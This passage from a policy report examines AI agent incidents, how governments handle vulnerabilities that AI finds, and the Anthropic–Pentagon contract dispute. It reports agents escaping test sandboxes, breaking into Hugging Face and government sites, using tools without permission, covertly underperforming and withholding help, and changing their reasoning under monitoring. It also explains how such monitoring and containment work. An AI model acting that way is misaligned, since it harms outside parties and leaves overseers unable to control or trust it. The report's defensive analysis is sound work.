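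METR's findings are limited because OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry, restricted it almost entirely to a single week and allowed the researchers six days on its premises. Most of what is known about the weeks before and after comes from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI missed and what it changed

OpenAI missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. It now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

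OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, removed shared services that agents might attack and cut back permanent access rights, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also made monitoring compulsory whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something suspicious, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

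These changes did not prevent a smaller failure in September, when a research model in a supposedly offline environment gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. OpenAI had its own agents attack these connections, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests the barriers continuously. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it no longer relies "on sandboxing alone".

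This gives agencies a reason to check what "isolated" means on their own networks. A network with no physical link to the outside is much harder for an agent to leave than one with a few filtered connections, though staff may call both air-gapped. Even a perfect air gap protects only systems outside the network. It would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI's research computers, and a classified network holds the most sensitive data inside it.

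OpenAI's review also found that in June an agent gained unauthorised access to a government database of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The data were not secret and included no patients' personal information, according to LB.ua's *Премєр Австралії заявив про втручання штучного інтелекту в урядовий веб-сайт* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only in August, and it told Australian ministers on 10 September.

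An agent tried and failed to break into a website of the US Education Department's civil rights office, and others handled public data from the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in ways nobody had asked for. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the agencies found no sign that nonpublic information had been taken. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed unintended actions by Claude on some US government websites. These agents all came from outside the agencies, so the cases provide little evidence about what an agent might do with access that an agency had given it.

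### An agent that does less than it was asked

A model can also fail its buyer by doing too little without disclosing it. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16 per cent in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. OpenAI also reported, according to the same source, that the model had sometimes withheld help in ordinary use without telling anyone.

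IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, and that it considers excessive caution the most likely reason the model held back. Excessive caution should still worry a cyber-defence unit, because its staff ask for exploits and ways past monitoring software, and Astra held back on similar requests. A model that reports no serious flaws in a network may not have searched thoroughly. An agency can check this by planting known flaws, for example 20, in a test copy of the network before each scan. If the model finds only 12, the agency knows not to trust a report that the rest of the network has no serious flaws.

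### Do these incidents predict behaviour on classified networks?

There are reasonable grounds to doubt that the July incidents show how a purchased system would behave on a buyer's network. The July agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and many of their tasks were impossible. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in some cases fell more than a hundredfold. As of early December 2026, no comparable incident on a classified network is publicly known.

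Newer models may also be better behaved. On a test that OpenAI built after the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when run without production safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra never did. OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it used outside tools and services without asking permission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A buyer can take some comfort that the developer caught this before release.

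But Britain's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking when it tested whether the models would attack third parties in a simulated network. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, Financial Express reports. The two tests used different tasks, and Astra may have learned to avoid situations like the July incident without learning to respect limits in general. Astra did much better when the institute told it that anything not specifically listed was out of bounds, an instruction that an agency can add with almost no effort.

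Unwanted behaviour has also occurred outside tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company gave to a few of its own staff. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI withdrew it until the company had added monitoring and given users more control.

The lack of a public case on a classified network is weak evidence of safety, because an agency would probably keep such a case secret. Agents with broad access may also be rare on these networks so far, since even GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, reportedly offered no way to build them in September. The July incidents don't show how often a well-supervised agent will exceed its orders, but they give agencies reason to plan for the possibility.

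### Limiting what an agent can reach

Limiting an agent's access helps in much the same way whatever causes the agent to do harm. An agent that cannot open a file cannot leak it, whether it is acting on a dishonest employee's orders, a hidden instruction, a planted trigger or its own plan.

Suppose an agency has 2,000 machines, divided into 40 sections of 50, and wants an AI agent to scan them all for vulnerabilities once a month. One copy of the agent can scan one section in an hour. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent an account that can always read every machine. Forty copies can then finish the scan in an hour, but the account keeps its access for the other 719 hours of a 30-day month.

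| Arrangement | Machines readable at once | Hours open per month | Time to complete the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent access to everything | 2,000 | 720 | 1 hour |
| Access to everything, ending with the scan | 2,000 | 1 | 1 hour |
| Four sections at a time | 200 | 10 | 10 hours |
| One section at a time | 50 | 40 | 40 hours |

Closing the account after each scan is the best trade-off, because it doesn't lengthen the scan and it removes more than 99 per cent of the time in which someone could misuse the access. Dividing the network and scanning one section at a time takes 40 hours instead of one, but an agent that goes wrong can then read only 50 machines before it needs new permission.

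Running 40 copies at once, each confined to its own section, would avoid the delay. But this is safe only if the copies stay separate, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be separate too. Scanning the sections one at a time protects the network even if that separation fails. Each run must also start without notes from the previous one, or the agent will gradually build up a picture of the whole network.

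Working in sections also gives staff time to react. Under OpenAI's rule, up to an hour can pass between the monitors' first suspicion and a pause. An agent that misbehaved from the start could finish reading its section in that time, but staff could stop it before it started the next one. If 40 copies had access to everything, they would have read the entire network by then.

The agency can also limit what the agent reads on each machine. To spot outdated software, the agent needs version numbers and settings but not people's documents. Withholding the documents doesn't slow the work, but the agent will then miss passwords saved in files, which a real intruder would look for.

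Human approval is most useful before the agent changes something. Suppose the scan finds 400 suspected flaws, and the agent asks to test each one on a live machine, which might crash the machine. If a reviewer needs six minutes per request, the reviews take 40 hours of staff time. If the agency requires approval only for the 40 tests that involve essential services, the reviews take four hours. Requiring fewer approvals may also be safer, because a reviewer who faces 400 similar requests will probably start accepting them unread. Approval of changes does not, however, protect secrets that the agent has already read.

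These delays matter most when a new flaw becomes public and attackers start using it within hours. In that case the agency could let the agent query all 2,000 machines at once, but only for the version number of the affected program. The check would be fast and would reveal little to a compromised agent.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches, so monitoring a scan that costs $10,000 would add about $2,000. False alarms also interrupt real work. When OpenAI launched Astra, it warned that its extra security checks could sometimes slow or stop legitimate cyber defence (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

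Monitors that depend on a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol, and it sometimes wrote much less when told that someone was monitoring it. An agency should therefore enforce limits on the model through the network's access controls, which block forbidden requests regardless of what the model writes.

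## Should a state disclose the flaws its purchased models find?

When a purchased model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program, the agency can report it to the program's maker or keep it secret. If the agency reports it, the maker can write a patch that protects everyone who installs it, including the agency and its adversaries. Keeping the flaw secret lets spies or military hackers use it to enter foreign computers, but leaves the government's own copies of the program exposed to anyone else who finds it. An agency can sometimes protect its machines without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature, but doing this across a whole government might show observant outsiders roughly where the flaw is.

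Officials decide whether to disclose a flaw through an equities review, which weighs the competing interests, or "equities", of different parts of government. The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue for its own use, but in January 2020 it told Microsoft about a major vulnerability in Windows 10. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* (2020) notes that the Washington Post called that disclosure a major shift in the agency's approach.

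### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A working group under President George W. Bush recommended a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws in 2008, and the Obama administration wrote the first version in 2010. The public learned of it only in 2014, partly through a lawsuit, according to Ambastha's *Taking a Hard Look at the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2019). The first Trump administration replaced it with a public charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), which favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

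Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through Justice. The NSA, which often has the most to lose from the board's decisions, also serves as the secretariat and handles the paperwork.

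The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely adversaries are to discover the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and asks whether the government could get the same result another way. It also considers the harm to relations with companies and allies if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

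The secretariat must pass a submission to the other agencies within one working day. They have five working days to respond. If they disagree with the recommendation, their experts have another seven to reach agreement. If the experts can't agree, the dispute goes to the board, which meets monthly and votes if its members can't agree either. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government should inform the maker within seven working days if possible. Once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

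The board also has options between telling the maker everything and telling it nothing. It can publish protective advice without revealing the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or restrict how American agencies use what they know about it.

The charter makes exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with foreign or private partners, including non-disclosure agreements. The agency must still record a flaw that falls under an exception and report it to the board's chair, but the detailed rules are classified. Flaws that researchers or incident responders already plan to disclose quickly do not need review.

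The secretariat writes an annual report with an unclassified summary, and a later law requires reports to the congressional intelligence committees. In the first public count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that 39 flaws were disclosed in fiscal year 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in an earlier year. The count did not include the flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot work out how often it chooses secrecy.

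### Flaws that suppliers find

The process should apply if NSA staff find a new flaw by running Mythos, because the charter covers any newly discovered vulnerability that the government learns of and the public does not know. It doesn't matter whether a person or a model found the flaw. Ambastha points out that the process can also cover exploits that an agency buys on the market.

The rules are less clear when the supplier finds the flaw. If Anthropic's researchers report a flaw to the software's maker, the government has nothing to decide. If they share it with an agency under a confidentiality agreement, the exception for partners may apply. An agency might also buy a service that breaks into a device without learning how the method works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit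 the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

A purchase contract could prevent this by entitling the agency to the technical details of any flaw that the purchased model finds in other companies' software, and by stating that no confidentiality clause stops the agency from submitting those details for review. The supplier could still keep its search methods secret, as it might reasonably want to, because the board doesn't need to know how the model found the flaw.

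Suppliers now make similar decisions themselves. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private-sector equities process, because Anthropic chose who got Mythos first. Glasswing is defensive, so it does not have to weigh a flaw's value for spying. As a result, a company may have told a software maker about a flaw before the government's board meets to discuss keeping it secret.

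### Too many flaws for a committee

Glasswing's partners found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. Most didn't need a government review because companies were searching software to fix it. But they indicate what a large agency might find with the same tools.

Suppose government models produce 1,000 confirmed new flaws a month. Each department on the board would have to assess about 48 every working day to meet the five-day deadline. If the departments disagreed about one in ten, and the board spent 15 minutes on each dispute, it would need 25 hours of meetings a month. If it kept 50 flaws secret each month, it would also have 600 old decisions to reconsider each year. The process produced 39 disclosures in a year and was probably not designed for this volume.

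The obvious remedy is for agencies to disclose flaws by default and send the board only those that somebody wants to keep secret. The agency that wants secrecy would have to justify it, and the board would have time to examine its reasons.

*After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) argues that the expected flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities requires changes to the process. Daniel's view carries some weight because he was the White House cybersecurity coordinator who publicly explained the process in 2014. Older reform proposals dealt more with trust than with volume. NewsBreak's *What to do with cyber vulnerabilities?*, from the Biden administration years, recommended more transparency, a different agency to coordinate the process and more representation for privacy. Changing the coordinator would still be useful, because a secretariat has more influence over what the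 board sees when it must sort thousands of submissions.

The Trump administration has so far built a separate channel. A June 2026 executive order created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily share flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and passes the flaws to vendors through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle should help with flaws that everyone wants to fix, but it does not decide which ones the NSA may keep secret.

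Gold Eagle may make that question more pressing. Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* quotes the order as giving the NSA's director a part in setting up the clearinghouse. A company that reports a flaw for repair will want to know that the NSA's hackers cannot use it before a patch is ready. A rule against such use would deny the agency some opportunities, but without one, companies have a reason to report flaws elsewhere.

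In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say that the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Commentators cited by Faegre Drinker (2026) doubt that the Carnegie Mellon centre can handle the number of reports AI will produce, and warn that a single platform full of unpatched flaws would itself be a target. A large secret stock of flaws held by a government would be a target too.

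GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, publicly described an equivalent British process in 2018. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider a flaw first, and harder cases go to a more senior board and then to a committee under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The default is to disclose, and GCHQ reviews decisions to keep a flaw secret at least once a year. An official responsible for defence has the final say, whereas the American process gives more departments a vote. However, the centre is part of GCHQ, so its independence from the agency's hackers is limited. GCHQ also exempts some flaws from the process, including those that a foreign partner has already reviewed and shared.

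### Rediscovery

Secrecy is safest when nobody else is likely to find the flaw. Researchers call a second, independent discovery "rediscovery", and two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often it happens.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had built or collected them over 14 years. They compared the flaws these exploits used with those that became public and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of a stock each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Android and OpenSSL. They estimated that people independently rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent of these within a year.

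The difference comes largely from the data. The private group's flaws had survived long enough to become working exploits, so they were probably harder to find than average. The browser and phone flaws came from products that many researchers were searching, often for rewards. Both studies also omit unreported discoveries. If a Russian agency had quietly found one of the RAND group's flaws, the estimate would not include it. It was therefore uncertain how often adversaries rediscover flaws even before frontier models.

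A yearly rate understates the risk of keeping a flaw for longer. If the chance of rediscovery in a year is r, the flaw escapes notice for that year with probability 1 − r. It escapes for t years with probability (1 − r)^t, so the chance that someone finds it in that time is

1 − (1 − r)^t

At 20 per cent a year, for example, the flaw remains undiscovered after two years with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent.

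| Yearly rate of rediscovery | Basis | Chance of rediscovery within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's estimate | 11% |
| 20% | Upper estimate of Herr, Schneier and Morris | 36% |
| 60% | Assumed, for searchers with similar AI models | 84% |

The 60 per cent figure is illustrative, but there are good reasons to expect the rate to rise. Two agencies that give the same model the same code will probably get overlapping lists of flaws, whereas two people with different training may look in different places. Rival models may also overlap, since their developers train them on much of the same public code and security research. Cheap computing also lets more people search, and each can repeat the search many times.

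There is little direct evidence about how often different models find the same flaws. The best hint comes from a mid-May 2026 meeting where Microsoft engineers discussed Mythos. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, based on a recording of the meeting, reports that a manager treated 31 May as the day the rest of the world would have caught up. When an engineer asked whether adversaries would have Microsoft's bugs within a day of a public release, colleagues agreed. They were making a prediction, and perhaps trying to motivate tired staff, but they knew which flaws Mythos had found and how hard those flaws had been to find by other means.

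Officials evidently expect some overlap as well, since the White House (2026) lists reducing duplicate scanning among Gold Eagle's aims. Criminals have also begun to use AI to search for flaws. In testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Google described a group that had used a model to help find a zero-day and turn it into an exploit for mass attacks. Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw before the attacks could happen. As of June, this was the only confirmed case Google had seen, so it does not show that criminals do this often.

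If the Microsoft engineers were right, rediscovery would come in bursts rather than at a constant yearly rate, with many people finding the same flaws in the days after a new model's release and fewer finding the rest later. An annual review could come months too late, so the board should reconsider the flaws it has kept secret whenever a substantially better model becomes widely available. It could also have staff run widely available models on the affected software, inside a sealed network, to see whether they find those flaws. If a cheap open-weight model finds one within hours, there is little reason left to keep that flaw secret.

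Software may contain so many flaws that even powerful models mostly find different ones. An adversary would then be less likely to find the particular flaw a state has kept secret, and disclosing it would protect few people. OODA Loop quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who points out that removing one flaw out of six is a clear improvement, while removing one out of six thousand achieves almost nothing.

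Some attacks need several flaws. Suppose an attack uses three, each with a 36 per cent chance of rediscovery within two years. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that outsiders find all three is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, or about 5 per cent. But an adversary with the same model might well find all three together. The agency that keeps the flaws secret can also lose the attack if any one of them is patched. Assuming independence again, the chance that outsiders find at least one is 74 per cent.

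If an agency keeps 20 flaws secret and RAND's low rate applies to each independently, the chance that outsiders find at least one within two years is 90 per cent. But an agency with 20 ways into the same kind of system can disclose most of them and still have a way in. When models make flaws easier to find, outsiders are more likely to discover the ones an agency keeps secret, and the agency can also replace them more easily.

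It also matters who else finds the flaw. If the software's maker does, the agency loses a tool but the public is safer. Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433 flaws that the company fixed in one Chrome update in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). When a product's maker has good models and money to spend, it may now be the most likely to find a flaw the agency already knows about. Small open-source projects have less capacity to search their own code, so an adversary has a better chance of finding a flaw before they do.

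### The NSA's search of Microsoft software

The NSA's reported tests of Mythos on Microsoft products would be an obvious occasion for an equities review. Curry notes that the officials who described the tests did not reveal what the model found or whether the agency already knew of the flaws. It is also not public whether the NSA reported any findings to Microsoft.

The case for keeping some of the flaws secret is that Microsoft's software runs on computers worldwide, including those of governments the NSA spies on. A flaw nobody else knows about could give the agency covert access for years. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that a state with a model like Mythos would probably want to use it to gather intelligence and establish a hidden presence in networks. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, described such operations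 as a race between the attacker trying to use a flaw and the defender trying to fix it.

If American models are better than Chinese ones at finding flaws, Microsoft may discover a flaw the NSA has found before a Chinese agency does. Chen Libo, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says frontier models have made finding flaws a fairly ordinary skill, but that Chinese models still lag at finding bugs in mature, widely used software. His remarks appeared in *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security*, an article in the state-run Global Times that argues for stronger domestic models, so he had some reason to stress the gap.

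But Microsoft had Mythos too. ProPublica reports that the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April 2026 alone, and more than that in the first half of May. Microsoft can also search its complete source code. If the NSA keeps secret a serious flaw it finds with the same model, the flaw may therefore be useful only briefly, and American agencies that run the same products stay exposed until Microsoft finds it.

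Disclosure also has a practical drawback, because Microsoft was already finding bugs faster than it could patch them. An NSA report that merely repeated Mythos's output would add to that backlog, but one that included a confirmed severity, evidence of how an attacker could use the flaw and perhaps a suggested patch would save Microsoft work.

The order in which Microsoft fixes bugs also affects which undisclosed flaws stay usable. Its records show that it fixed critical and important bugs first, planned to deal with moderate ones eventually and did not mention low-severity ones. The flaws most likely to remain useful to the NSA are therefore minor ones that it can chain together into a serious attack. Mythos can build such chains, so adversaries with similar models may do the same. If the NSA learns that a supposedly minor flaw completes a dangerous chain, Microsoft needs that information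 more than another report of an obvious bug.

On balance, the NSA should disclose most of the flaws it finds in Microsoft's products. The US government depends heavily on them, and the company is likely to find many of the same flaws anyway. An exception makes sense when the agency needs a flaw for a specific, important operation and has no good substitute. Even then, permission to withhold the flaw should last weeks or months, with a prompt review if Microsoft's patches or a new model suggest that others are close to finding it.

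### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, promptly reported them to the US government, and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

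Nobody has said whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, the same flaws were discovered twice within months. Even if they found different ones, two laboratories reached new results in the same specialised field at about the same time, which suggests that others could follow. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

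The usual choice between disclosure and secrecy is poorly suited to this case. A maker can write a patch for most software flaws in days or weeks, but when an algorithm's mathematics is weak, organisations have to replace the algorithm in every product and protocol that uses it, which can take years. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, already exists. It is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, and the companies say their findings do not affect the US standards for it. They plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

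Publishing the results in full now would let independent cryptographers check them and show organisations exactly which systems to replace first. It would also give every capable intelligence service a method for attacking organisations that had not finished replacing their systems. Complete secrecy would keep that method from adversaries, but organisations would have less reason to hurry, and the NSA could be tempted to use the weaknesses to read foreign messages while Americans remained exposed to anyone who rediscovered them.

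The companies and the government took a middle course that resembles one of the charter's options, publishing protective advice without revealing the flaw. On 2 December US security agencies called for faster upgrades, and the companies' statement then gave the reason. This approach tells defenders what to do without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw. It also reveals that a flaw exists, which may lead adversaries to search harder. A fast migration protects future messages but not encrypted ones that intelligence services have already copied and may try to read later.

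It is unclear whether the equities board reviewed the weaknesses. Under the charter, flaws in NSA-approved cryptography go to the NSA, which must then submit them to the board. The agency that would gain most from reading foreign messages therefore controls this route to the board, although it also has a defensive role. Because the companies found the weaknesses themselves, they had more influence over disclosure than if agency staff had found them with a purchased model.

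The NSA reportedly also tried to limit further discoveries. It asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, citing the Financial Times, describes a narrower request to confine such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. With small teams, fewer people could leak a method. A complete halt would do more harm, because defenders would stop learning which systems were weak while foreign researchers continued. The companies made a similar argument in their statement, though they also have a commercial interest in continuing.

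The government has a good case for withholding the methods for now, since organisations can start replacing old cryptography without them. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify for long, because an organisation with thousands of systems cannot replace everything at once and may spend its first months on the wrong ones. But the names would tell attackers where to search, so the government could first brief the operators of essential systems in confidence, then publish the names on a fixed date. Setting a date would prevent the delay from quietly becoming permanent while the NSA took advantage of it.

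## Who controls the model after the sale?

A government that runs a frontier model on its own servers still depends on the company that trained it. The company can restrict the model's use by contract, train it to refuse certain requests and decide what the next version will do. The Pentagon argues that no supplier should be able to limit or halt a lawful military operation in these ways, because commanders, unlike software companies, answer to elected officials. Anthropic and its supporters argue that such limits restrain misuse and reflect what the model can do reliably, and that its developer is well placed to judge that reliability.

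### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

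Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits on weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Tests could settle the argument about weapons, and better models could make it obsolete. A promise to obey the law does not resolve his objection to surveillance, because part of that objection is that the law itself is inadequate.

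On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

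The two sides disagree about how much control Anthropic wanted. Michael said that at a December meeting the company's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* summarises a sworn statement by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, that the company never sought a role in approving operations and offered contract wording to make this clear. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic may have meant the call as a concession, because the two bans would otherwise have had no exceptions. But a commander in the middle of an operation would still have needed a company's permission, and the department had good reason to reject that.

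### Two designations under two statutes

Amodei publicly refused the term on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March he formally designated it under two statutes.

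| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
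| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The government won on 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes require the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Michael, who had also led the negotiations, gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's insistence on its own terms, its hostility in the press, and its questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026)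 notes that press reports in the court record identify that operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarised the dispute as one over who decides what functions are safe for an AI tool to perform. Her final ruling in August left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers but rejected almost everything else it had done.

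Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking or hidden code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had changed its account of the risk. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it had no access to the installed model, he wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect.

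The procedure was also faulty. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The statute requires the department to send Congress a discussion of milder measures, but it sent none. Government lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with believing the company was a potential saboteur.

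Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also issued a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

The designation under § 4713 remained in effect longer. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Department of War obtains AI during a war.

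The judges also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. The law firm Jones Walker predicted that the technical case for the designation would fail if the judges read the evidence as Lin had. On 25 September, however, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The majority opinion, by Judge Gregory Katsas with Judge Neomi Rao, starts with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated this training as a way to "manipulate" the product's design and operation. The judges rejected Anthropic's argument that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the statute to people with bad motives. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but ruled that the statute depends "on what Anthropic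 does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). They did not dispute Lin's conclusion, because § 3252 refers to an adversary and § 4713 does not.

The majority also accepted that milder measures would have been inadequate. It credited Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It thought ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have harmed Anthropic's reputation just as much, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. The majority found that a hearing after the designation satisfied due process because the department had to act quickly.

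The two courts disagree most directly about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's chronology. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, and the department had responded with a contract worth up to $200 million. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of military AI in January 2026, and the talks continued. The department acted only after he refused the contract term. This sequence is good evidence that the refusal was the main cause, but it does not show that Anthropic's speech played no part. Michael's memorandum lists the company's hostility in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen, so the majority's finding of no causal connection is hard to accept.

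Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and so should cover only deceptive or subversive manipulation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor who disagrees with the secretary about terms must now give in or "risk being designated a national security threat". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

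### Do open contractual limits fit the definition?

A contract term alone does not fit either statute well. Suppose a supplier's contract forbids surveillance of Americans, and an agency uses the model for it anyway. The model works as it did before. The supplier can complain, sue or end the contract, but it has not altered the design or operation of any system. Claude Gov's usage policy was a restriction of this kind, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

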